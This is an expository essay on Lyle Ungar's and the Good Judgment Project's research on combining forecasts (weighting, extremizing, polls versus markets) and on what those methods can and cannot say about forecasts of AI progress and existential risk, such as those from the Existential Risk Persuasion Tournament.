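# Lessons of Lyle Ungar's aggregation research for forecasting AI progress and risk

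## What the Good Judgment Project tournaments found about combining forecasts

Forecast aggregation combines several people's forecasts of the same event into one. If five analysts put the chance of a coup at 10, 20, 20, 35 and 60 per cent, there are several rules for turning those numbers into a single probability, and some are more accurate than others. Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on such rules as a member of the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team that forecast world events in a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015. Researchers have since applied the project's methods to forecasts of AI progress and risk, mainly in tournaments run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Whether the methods work as well there depends a good deal on what the original tournaments tested.

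On the University of Pennsylvania project page *Forecasting and group decision making*, Ungar described the statistical work as open problems in how to transform the probabilities people state and how to weight each person by confidence, expertise and cognitive style. Ungar also co-wrote most of the project's main papers on aggregation. An early one, *The Good Judgment Project*, by Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, compared four ways of organising more than 2,000 forecasters. Teams and prediction markets both did better than the averaged forecasts of people working alone. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast.

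### The tournament and its scoring

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to find better ways of eliciting and combining forecasts. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one of them, the Good Judgment Project (GJP). *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) reports that each team submitted daily forecasts on every open question, by whatever method it chose, and that only GJP remained after the second year. Over four years, its volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, more than four in five were men, and they had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in,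 so they were not a cross-section of the public.

IARPA asked about elections, wars, epidemics, treaties and markets. Its questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012 and who would become president of Russia in 2012. Every question had a closing date and an answer that a referee could look up. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) puts the median duration at 82 days across all four seasons, with half of the questions lasting between 40 and 153 days.

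IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. The GJP papers add the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no". Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. Other researchers count only one of the two gaps, which halves every figure. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, for example, give 0.25 as the score for a constant 50% in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. GJP averaged the score over every day that a question was open, so forecasters scored better if they were right early than if they were right only just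 before the question closed.

### Training, teams and tracking

The project used the tournament to run experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 2,246 people to different kinds of training and different levels of contact with other forecasters. Some got no training, some took a module on imagining scenarios, and some took a module on probability, which taught them to start from base rates (how often events of that kind happen), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Each module took about 45 minutes. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, some worked in teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction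 market.

In the second year, the project kept what had worked and added a new condition. Mellers and colleagues took the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, five from each experimental condition, and put these 60 people in five teams of twelve. They were the first superforecasters. The project repeated the selection after each season, based only on accuracy on that season's questions, not credentials.

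The second-year scores below are averages of individual forecasters' Brier scores, on questions that were open for at least a month.

| Condition (year 2) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
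| Teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle of a question's life, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, teamwork cut it by about 18%, and the two together cut it by 28%. The training effect may be an underestimate, since some people in the second year's untrained group had taken the scenario module the year before. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained individuals, and they did better in the first week of a question than untrained individuals did in the last week.

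That last comparison was not randomised. Mellers and colleagues chose the superforecasters for their accuracy and then put them in teams together, with no matching group of top performers who stayed in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of regular teams made 1.6, so the effects of selection, teammates and effort are hard to separate. The experiment does rule out luck as the main explanation, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year and the superforecasters did not.

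The better methods could also fail badly. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which the organisers counted as such a clash. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single case like this has little effect on an average over 199 questions, but it would matter more to someone mainly interested in rare events.

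These figures all describe individual forecasters. Statistical aggregation was a later step that separately improved accuracy, and Mellers and colleagues credit the tournament win to the combination of individual accuracy and aggregation. Their best formula weighted forecasters unequally, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

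Performance weighting gives more influence to people who have been more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues describe how the project did this in its fourth and last season, using settings it had estimated from the first three.

The formula first dropped stale forecasts, keeping roughly the most recent 20% on each question for ordinary forecasters in teams. For superforecasters, who updated far more often, it kept between half and three quarters, depending on the version.

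The project then took a weighted average of the remaining forecasts, with past accuracy counting most. It measured accuracy by comparing each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, because volunteers chose their own questions and a raw average would have favored those who chose easy ones. It gave less weight to how often a person updated, how much time they spent on the site, and how they scored on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Among ordinary forecasters, the most accurate person had about 16 times the weight of the median one.

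Finally the formula extremized the average, moving it away from the middle to correct for excessive caution, so that 70% became about 78%.

On the fourth season's 136 questions, the plain average of ordinary team forecasters scored 0.228 and the full formula 0.203, an improvement of 11%. Atanasov and colleagues give one figure for the formula's three steps together, so we can't tell from it how much the weights contributed. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that the algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Because the comparison is with a control group, this larger figure probably includes the benefits of training and teamwork as well as those of the formula.

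Selecting superforecasters improved accuracy more than the formula did. An unweighted average of 139 superforecasters scored 0.166 (lower is better), well ahead of the full formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters, and applying the formula to the superforecasters improved their score only to 0.156. Atanasov and colleagues then drew ten random pairs of superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair. The unweighted average of every pair beat the formula applied to the ordinary forecasters. Selection is a crude kind of performance weighting that gives 98% of people a weight of zero. Both selection and weighting require many questions that have already resolved. Even with 85 to 147 such questions a season, the correlation between an ordinary poll forecaster's rank in one season and in the next was only 0.38.

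### Polls against markets

Economists have often favoured prediction markets over surveys because traders have a reason to correct a wrong price. GJP tested this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), co-authored by Ungar. The study randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market or to a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities outright, receive Brier scores, and have their forecasts combined by formula. It covered 261 events over two seasons. Superforecasters were left out, Pavel Atanasov told Penn Today in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

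In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market when the researchers discounted older forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. Their lead was greatest at the start of long questions. A common summary of the experiment, that polls beat markets, therefore applies to team polls with all these adjustments, not to a simple average.

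The same split helps explain some percentages that AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, collected in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In one quoted passage, ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. The markets' lead over ordinary teams fits the 2017 result if the team figure refers to forecasts without the full formula.

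The project's last season weakened the case for polls. The markets of the 2017 experiment were continuous double auctions, where a trader can only deal if another trader has posted an offer. In its third season GJP also ran a market with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues found that this second design scored 0.211 against 0.245 for the auction, with the largest differences on questions that drew few traders. They used the better design in the fourth season and set it against team polls with the full formula:

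| Season 4, 136 questions | Market | Team poll, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls are slightly ahead in both rows, but the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant. The difference between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, about 21%, is significant. The small lead of the superforecasters' poll may come more from extremizing than from better judgment. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the superforecaster market's prices by the same amount as the poll, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Most superforecasters who had a choice of method also stayed with polls, so the superforecaster row is not a clean experiment.

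Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, combined market prices with probabilities that people reported directly. The combination was more accurate than the prices alone, so traders evidently knew things that their trades had not fully conveyed.

Good Judgment's newer *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money betting site, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Superforecasters averaged 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Good Judgment is the company that grew out of GJP, and it sells superforecasters' predictions. The test also compares a poll of selected forecasters with a market whose traders were not selected, and in GJP's own data selection made a larger difference than the choice between a poll and a market.

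### The 30% advantage over intelligence analysts

The evidence is narrower than the best-known claim from the tournament, which is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. People arguing about AI give weight to superforecasters' views in large part because of this claim, since it suggests that skilled generalists can forecast better than specialists who know more.

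The analysts were users of a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market opened in 2010, traded in points instead of money, drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and lost its funding in 2020. The 30% figure became public in November 2013, when David Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in the project in his *Washington Post* column. IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues later made the formal comparison and found that, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

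That method pooled regular forecasters with superforecasters, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, have acknowledged. They have also acknowledged that no superforecaster market existed that year and that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and they do not know which data he had seen. Penn Today nevertheless attributed the 30% to superforecasters, as many others have.

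Another objection is that Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts that had been combined in different ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, notes that they compared a weighted and extremized poll, which scored 0.15, with a market of analysts, which scored 0.23 (lower is better). GJP's own market of amateurs did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse. Some of the poll's 34.7% advantage must therefore come from the formula, and a poll of analysts with the same formula might have closed much of the gap.

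The argument is persuasive, but it does not settle how much of the 35% lead over the analysts' market came from the formula. In the comments on the review, Tim Oliver listed other explanations that Goldstein and colleagues had raised, including that GJP paid its forecasters and that analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Yagudin agreed that "likely partly" was about as much as the evidence allowed. Yagudin also treats the GJP market and the GJP poll as roughly the same pool of people, but that season's superforecasters all worked in polls. The following season, when the project compared polls and markets with similar people in each, the full formula beat the markets by 6% among ordinary forecasters and 10% among superforecasters. Both leads are far short of 35%, although the analysts' market may have been thinner and easier to beat.

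The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. They chose their own questions, and Christian Ruhl, commenting on the same review, wondered whether a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, observed that the market's users were a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. Their results could therefore understate how well domain experts forecast in their own fields and overstate how well analysts in general forecast.

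A large group of trained amateurs, with a good formula for combining their forecasts, still beat a prediction market of professionals who had access to secret information. That is impressive, but it gives little support to the idea that generalists beat specialists in a technical field. The Arb reviewers found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and they report an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. They gave a 40% chance that expertise significantly improves forecasts about machine learning, which is high enough that it might be better to recruit competent researchers who like forecasting than to rely on generalists.

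### Questions that resolve decades from now

No question in the first two seasons of these experiments was open for more than 418 days. Many questions about AI risk involve both long-term trends and rare events, which Atanasov and colleagues say need separate study.

Long-range questions are difficult for markets partly because traders must wait for their payoff. Atanasov and colleagues suspected that GJP's traders avoided questions that would pay off only months later, even though they were using play money. With real money, the problem grows with the horizon. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar payable in thirty years is worth about 31 cents today, so a one-dollar contract on something certain to happen by then would trade at around 31 cents unless the exchange paid interest on the stakes. A contract on human extinction would trade near zero however likely traders thought extinction was,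 because buyers would lose their stake if humanity survived, and nobody would be left to pay or collect if it didn't.

A poll can cover a distant event because nobody has to tie up money to state a probability. But the polls that beat the markets used outcomes to give forecasters feedback, identify superforecasters, and set both the weights and the amount of extremizing. For an event in 2060, all of this would have to be based on shorter-term questions, on the assumption that skill at those carries over. Without that assumption, only the simple average is left, and polls of that kind lost to the market in both seasons of the 2017 experiment.

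## Why extremizing works, and when it should not be used

Extremizing was the last step in the Good Judgment Project's formula. It might turn a large group's average forecast of 70% into 78%, even though most of the group may never have gone that high. Ungar and colleagues gave two arguments for doing this, and both hold up fairly well for the questions the project asked. But the usual formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction when an event is rare, and many questions about AI risk concern events that forecasters consider very unlikely.

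### The log-odds formula

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, a paper that Ungar co-wrote, combined forecasts on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no end in either direction. The formula averages the log-odds of N forecasters, multiplies the average by a factor a, and converts the result back to a probability:

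L = a × (1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

When a is 1, the formula gives the geometric mean of odds, and when a is above 1, it extremizes that mean. For example, an average of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73, a value that later theory supports for large groups, gives 1.47, which is a probability of about 81%. The project adjusted 70% to about 78%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

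The choice of aggregation rule can change the forecast a good deal. The five coup forecasts from earlier (10%, 20%, 20%, 35% and 60%) have a mean of 29%, a median of 20% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 26%. With an extremizing factor of 1.73, the formula gives 14%.

Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events and found it more accurate than several widely used alternatives. They describe it as robust against overfitting because it has only one parameter. Still, 69 outcomes is not much data for estimating even one parameter, however many people made forecasts.

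### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives one reason about random error and one about missing information.

Random error pulls average forecasts towards 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose considered judgment is 95% can err downwards by 30 points but upwards by only 5. The median avoids this effect because it depends on the middle forecast, not on how far away the others are. The mean of the log-odds arguably avoids it too.

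Missing information affects all three averages. Individual forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence will rightly state cautious probabilities. But the group has more evidence than any of its members, so its forecast should be less cautious. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which several people each assign an event a 90% probability, based on different evidence. Their combined evidence justifies a probability above 90%, but the mean and the median are both 90%. Using medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute prefers, therefore removes only one of the two distortions.

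Satopää and Ungar also prove a more general result. Suppose every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time. If their forecasts differ, a weighted average of them will not be well calibrated. It will be too close to the overall frequency of the event.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to tiny probabilities than the mean is. If one person gives an event 10% and another gives it 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. If the second person says 1 in 100,000 instead, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.1%. This sensitivity is useful if the second person has good reason for the lower number, but harmful if they added the extra zeros carelessly. A forecast of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so researchers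 have to replace it with some small number before taking the geometric mean of odds.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that takes the other side of this argument, describes three events of which exactly one must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get one third, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Extremizing that average by a factor of 1.73 lowers each event to about 22% and the total to about 66%. Rescaling can bring the total back to 100%, but it only works if the forecasters have covered every possible outcome.

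### Shared and separate evidence

How far the average should move depends on how much evidence the forecasters have in common. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) introduces this point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that it was picked rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

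If they both saw the same flip, they share one piece of evidence, and the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, reaching 4 to 1, and the right combined forecast is 4/5. The correct factor in the log-odds formula is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't work out the right factor from them alone.

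Their full model replaces the flips with a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool and states the correct probability given that sum. The parts can overlap, and the less they overlap, the more extremizing the average needs. For forecasters who all have the same amount of evidence and share the same proportion of it with each other, the paper gives a formula for the factor. If ten people each have a tenth of the relevant evidence, the formula gives these values:

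| Share of evidence that any two forecasters have in common | Factor |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 7.3 |

These factors apply to the probit scale, which is very similar to log-odds.

The paper's main proposition is that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt, unless all the forecasters have the same information. The paper describes this exception as forecasters having equal amounts of information, but under its own formula extremizing is warranted in that case too, so the exception must be identical information. The proposition assumes that every forecaster is well calibrated, that the evidence follows a normal distribution, and that the event had an even chance before anyone saw evidence. It concerns only the direction of a small adjustment, and the ideal extremizing factor on a particular question can take any value, even a negative one.

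Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity. They expect it to decrease when forecasters collaborate or share resources, and when the problem is hard. They write that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because each member already knows most of what the others know.

The effect of expertise is less straightforward than this list suggests, because the same paper reports that GJP forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing. The model is consistent with both results. If overlap stays the same, better-informed forecasters need a larger extremizing factor. But overlap can't always stay the same as forecasters learn more, because two people who each have 80% of the evidence must share at least three quarters of what they know. A panel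 of specialists who all read the same papers could therefore need less extremizing than a mixed group that knows less.

The paper also includes a small test on forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters. The mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128 and the model's extremized forecast 0.123. These scores count the squared error for only one of the two outcomes. The gain is modest, as one would expect for superforecasters.

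### Rare events

This model depends heavily on the assumption that the event starts with an even chance of happening. Satopää and colleagues chose 50% for simplicity and left other starting points to later research. From a 50% start, moving a forecast further in the direction of the evidence also moves it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. But when an event starts out unlikely, following the evidence further can mean moving away from the nearer end.

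The log-odds formula fails for a basket of 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin. If a coin drawn from this basket lands heads once, the probability that it is the two-headed one rises from 1% to about 2%, and a second heads raises it to about 3.9%. So if two forecasters saw different flips of the coin and both say 2%, the right combined forecast is about 3.9%. The formula with a factor of 2, which was exactly right for the first basket, gives 0.04%.

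Satopää and Ungar therefore redefine extremizing as a move away from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and forecasters on average say 30% for tomorrow, their evidence points towards rain, and the combined forecast should be above 30%. The usual rule would put it below 30%. Powell and colleagues also consider movement away from the prior probability the more precise definition.

Jaime Sevilla writes this as a log-odds formula in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). If b is the log-odds of the base rate, then

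L = b + a × (average log-odds − b)

With a base rate of 50%, b is 0 and this is the original formula. The table applies it to an average forecast of 3%, with a factor of 1.73 and hypothetical base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 27% |

Depending on the base rate, the same forecasts can thus support almost any conclusion from negligible risk to more than one in four. The extremizing factor matters much less. With a base rate of 1%, reducing the factor from 1.73 to 1.5 lowers the answer from 6.5% to 5.1%. Forecasters can take a base rate for rain from a long record, but there is no such record for an unprecedented catastrophe, and they may disagree about the starting point more than about anything they have learned since.

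A commenter on Sevilla's post suggested two ways to estimate a baseline. One is to use an earlier combined forecast on the same question. The other is to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, and then extremize the experts' forecasts away from theirs. These non-experts should do very little research, because if they read what the experts have read, their forecasts will contain much of the evidence that the baseline is supposed to leave out.

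### When the average is already too extreme

Sometimes it is better to anti-extremize, which means moving the average back towards the prior (the starting probability). *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that this can be true even when every forecaster reasons perfectly. The paper explains extremizing as a way to remove double counting. Each expert's forecast gives some weight to the prior, and the combined forecast should include that weight only once. Evidence that several experts have seen is also double counted, and correcting for that can move the forecast back towards the prior.

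In one of the paper's examples, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, starting from the assumption that every default rate is equally likely. The first has seen two loans, both of which defaulted, and says 75%. Suppose the second has seen one default in two loans and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If the four loans were all different, then three out of four defaulted and the correct forecast is 67%, which is more extreme than the average. If both analysts saw the same defaulted loan, they have seen only three loans between them, two of which defaulted. The correct forecast is then 60%, which is less extreme than the average.

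The paper tests a formula with a base-rate term on about a million mortgages, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were bad purchases. The forecasters were three machine-learning models. The best version of the formula extremized the average in about 80% of cases and anti-extremized it in the rest. It was narrowly the most accurate method in both tests. On the mortgages its log score, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.2327, compared with 0.2329 for the log-odds formula without a base rate. So a formula without a base rate can be almost as accurate when there are plenty of outcomes to fit its other parameters to, but there are no such outcomes for a 3% forecast of something that has never happened.

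### How much to extremize

The factors in the early papers came from past outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, instead looked for a factor that would work tolerably well whatever the experts knew. In their setup, someone chooses a rule for combining forecasts, and an adversary then arranges the experts' information to make the rule do as badly as possible.

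The adversary must meet one condition, which is roughly that each additional expert's information adds less than the one before. Without this condition, there are no guarantees for any rule. For example, two people might each know one random digit, 0 or 1, where the event happens only if the digits differ. Either digit alone gives no information about the event, so both people say 50%, but the two digits together determine the outcome.

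Neyman and Roughgarden score an aggregation rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it guarantees, where 1 means doing as well as someone who knows everything the experts know. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 0.20, averaging all five guarantees 0.336, and extremizing the average away from a known prior guarantees 0.412. The best extremizing factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If the prior is unknown, no method can do much better than the plain average.

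This is a good argument for extremizing when there is an agreed starting point, but a weak one otherwise. The theorem is about averages of numerical estimates, such as estimates of economic growth, and Sevilla extends it by applying the factor to log-odds. With a 1% base rate, this turns a 3% average into about 6.5%, whereas applying the factor directly to probabilities gives about 4.5%.

Sevilla had been sceptical of extremizing, because researchers who choose the best factor after seeing the outcomes risk overfitting. A factor derived from theory avoids that problem, so Sevilla tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. These are the Brier scores with more weight on recent forecasts, again counting only one gap:

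| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Same, extremized from 50% with a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Same, extremized from 50% with the theoretical factor | 0.111 |
| Same, extremized from 36% with the theoretical factor | 0.106 |

The fifth row is the best evidence here against the overfitting objection, because the theoretical factor did as well as one fitted to these same questions. The last row looks better, but Sevilla acknowledges that it benefits from hindsight, because 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes". A forecaster at the time would have had to estimate that share from earlier questions. Sevilla found the share fairly stable on Metaculus, but recommends the base-rate version only where it is stable.

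Neyman had reservations too, according to Sevilla. He doubted that the guarantee measures what people most want from a combined forecast, questioned what a "prior" means in this setting, and argued that the factor should ultimately come from data. One of the theorem's two authors wrote in the comments that a fixed factor is probably not the best approach. When forecasts are close together, the forecasters probably share more evidence, so the average needs less extremizing.

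Language models offer another test, since different models have learned from much of the same text. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared ways of combining forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The median and the trimmed mean scored 0.197, while the geometric mean and a log-odds method credited to Satopää and colleagues scored 0.194. Each score had a margin of error of more than 0.02. The paper does not say whether the log-odds average was extremized, so we can learn little about extremizing from this result. It does suggest that the choice among simple averages matters little for forecasters this similar.

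## How AI tournaments and panels combine forecasts

The Good Judgment Project set its weights and its extremizing factor using questions that had already closed. Nobody can do that for human extinction by 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that tournaments like the project's are poorly suited to such questions, even though Tetlock had led the project and Atanasov had run many of its experiments. The long-run questions matter more, but nobody can score them in time to learn from the result, and the answers to the short-run questions that organisers can score may have little to do with a catastrophe decades later.

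They also thought the Brier score was poorly suited to very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 1.96 and 2.00, although the second person thought the event was a hundred times less likely. A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is −4.6 for the first person and −9.2 for the second, so it penalises the second forecast much more heavily.

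Part of their remedy was to look for short-run questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about the long run. In one example, the early question is whether AI will score above 70% on a software engineering benchmark by 2030, and the final question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. To rate an early question, they took the gap between the average long-run forecast if the answer is yes and the average if it is no, then divided it by how much forecasters still disagree once they assume one answer. Their main proposal was a way to score forecasts without waiting for an outcome.

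### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organisers pay larger prizes for smaller squared gaps between the prediction and the actual median. Forecasters can therefore learn within days how well they did on a question about 2100.

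A scheme that rewards forecasters for predicting other people's opinions depends on their believing that those people are diligent and unbiased. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself doesn't favour the careful answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect anyone who does the work to reach the same number, their best choice is to do the work too.

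Private evidence is a harder problem for reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who finds a relevant article in an obscure language will score better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But evidence that only a few people have makes a group better informed than its members, and it is the main reason for extremizing. A scoring rule that discourages people from using such evidence could make their forecasts more alike without making them more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that both teams share.

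The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. They offered one group $100 prizes for coming closest to the truth and another group the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, they picked the winners at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 when paid for accuracy, −0.52 when paid for matching the panel, and −0.34 in the control group. The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the group paid for matching the panel did slightly but significantly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

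So a reciprocal prize can motivate people about as well as an ordinary one, at least for periods under four weeks and with a good panel to predict. (Superforecasters who took the same survey scored −0.87.) The 2022 paper predicts that reciprocal scoring will also slow the loss of accuracy at longer horizons, because quick feedback should make people more careful, but it describes the size of these benefits as guesswork.

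### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Williams and FRI, though another FRI post has the two numbers reversed. The experts worked in fields including AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them, and revised both the forecasts and the explanations in discussion with a team. FRI offered bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

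For questions that ran past 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score was based on that prediction, whereas in the 2021 experiment it was based on the forecast itself. FRI's published risk figures are medians of people's own forecasts, so the 2021 experiment supports them only indirectly.

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Those for AI are the ones *The Economist* reported, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

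| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI specialists, a small group. Only 23 of them answered questions about AI extinction in a survey after the tournament, and the AI specialists who took that survey had a median tournament forecast of 2%, not 3%. The 78 superforecasters who answered had a median tournament forecast of 0.225%. The medians change this much when some participants drop out, so they are too imprecise to read to two decimal places.

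The same survey asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Superforecasters said 1% and AI experts said 6%. Both groups gave higher probabilities under that assumption, but the experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', so disagreement about when such AI will arrive explains only part of the gap.

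Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite prizes for persuasion. They suspect that people mostly looked for evidence to confirm their views because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

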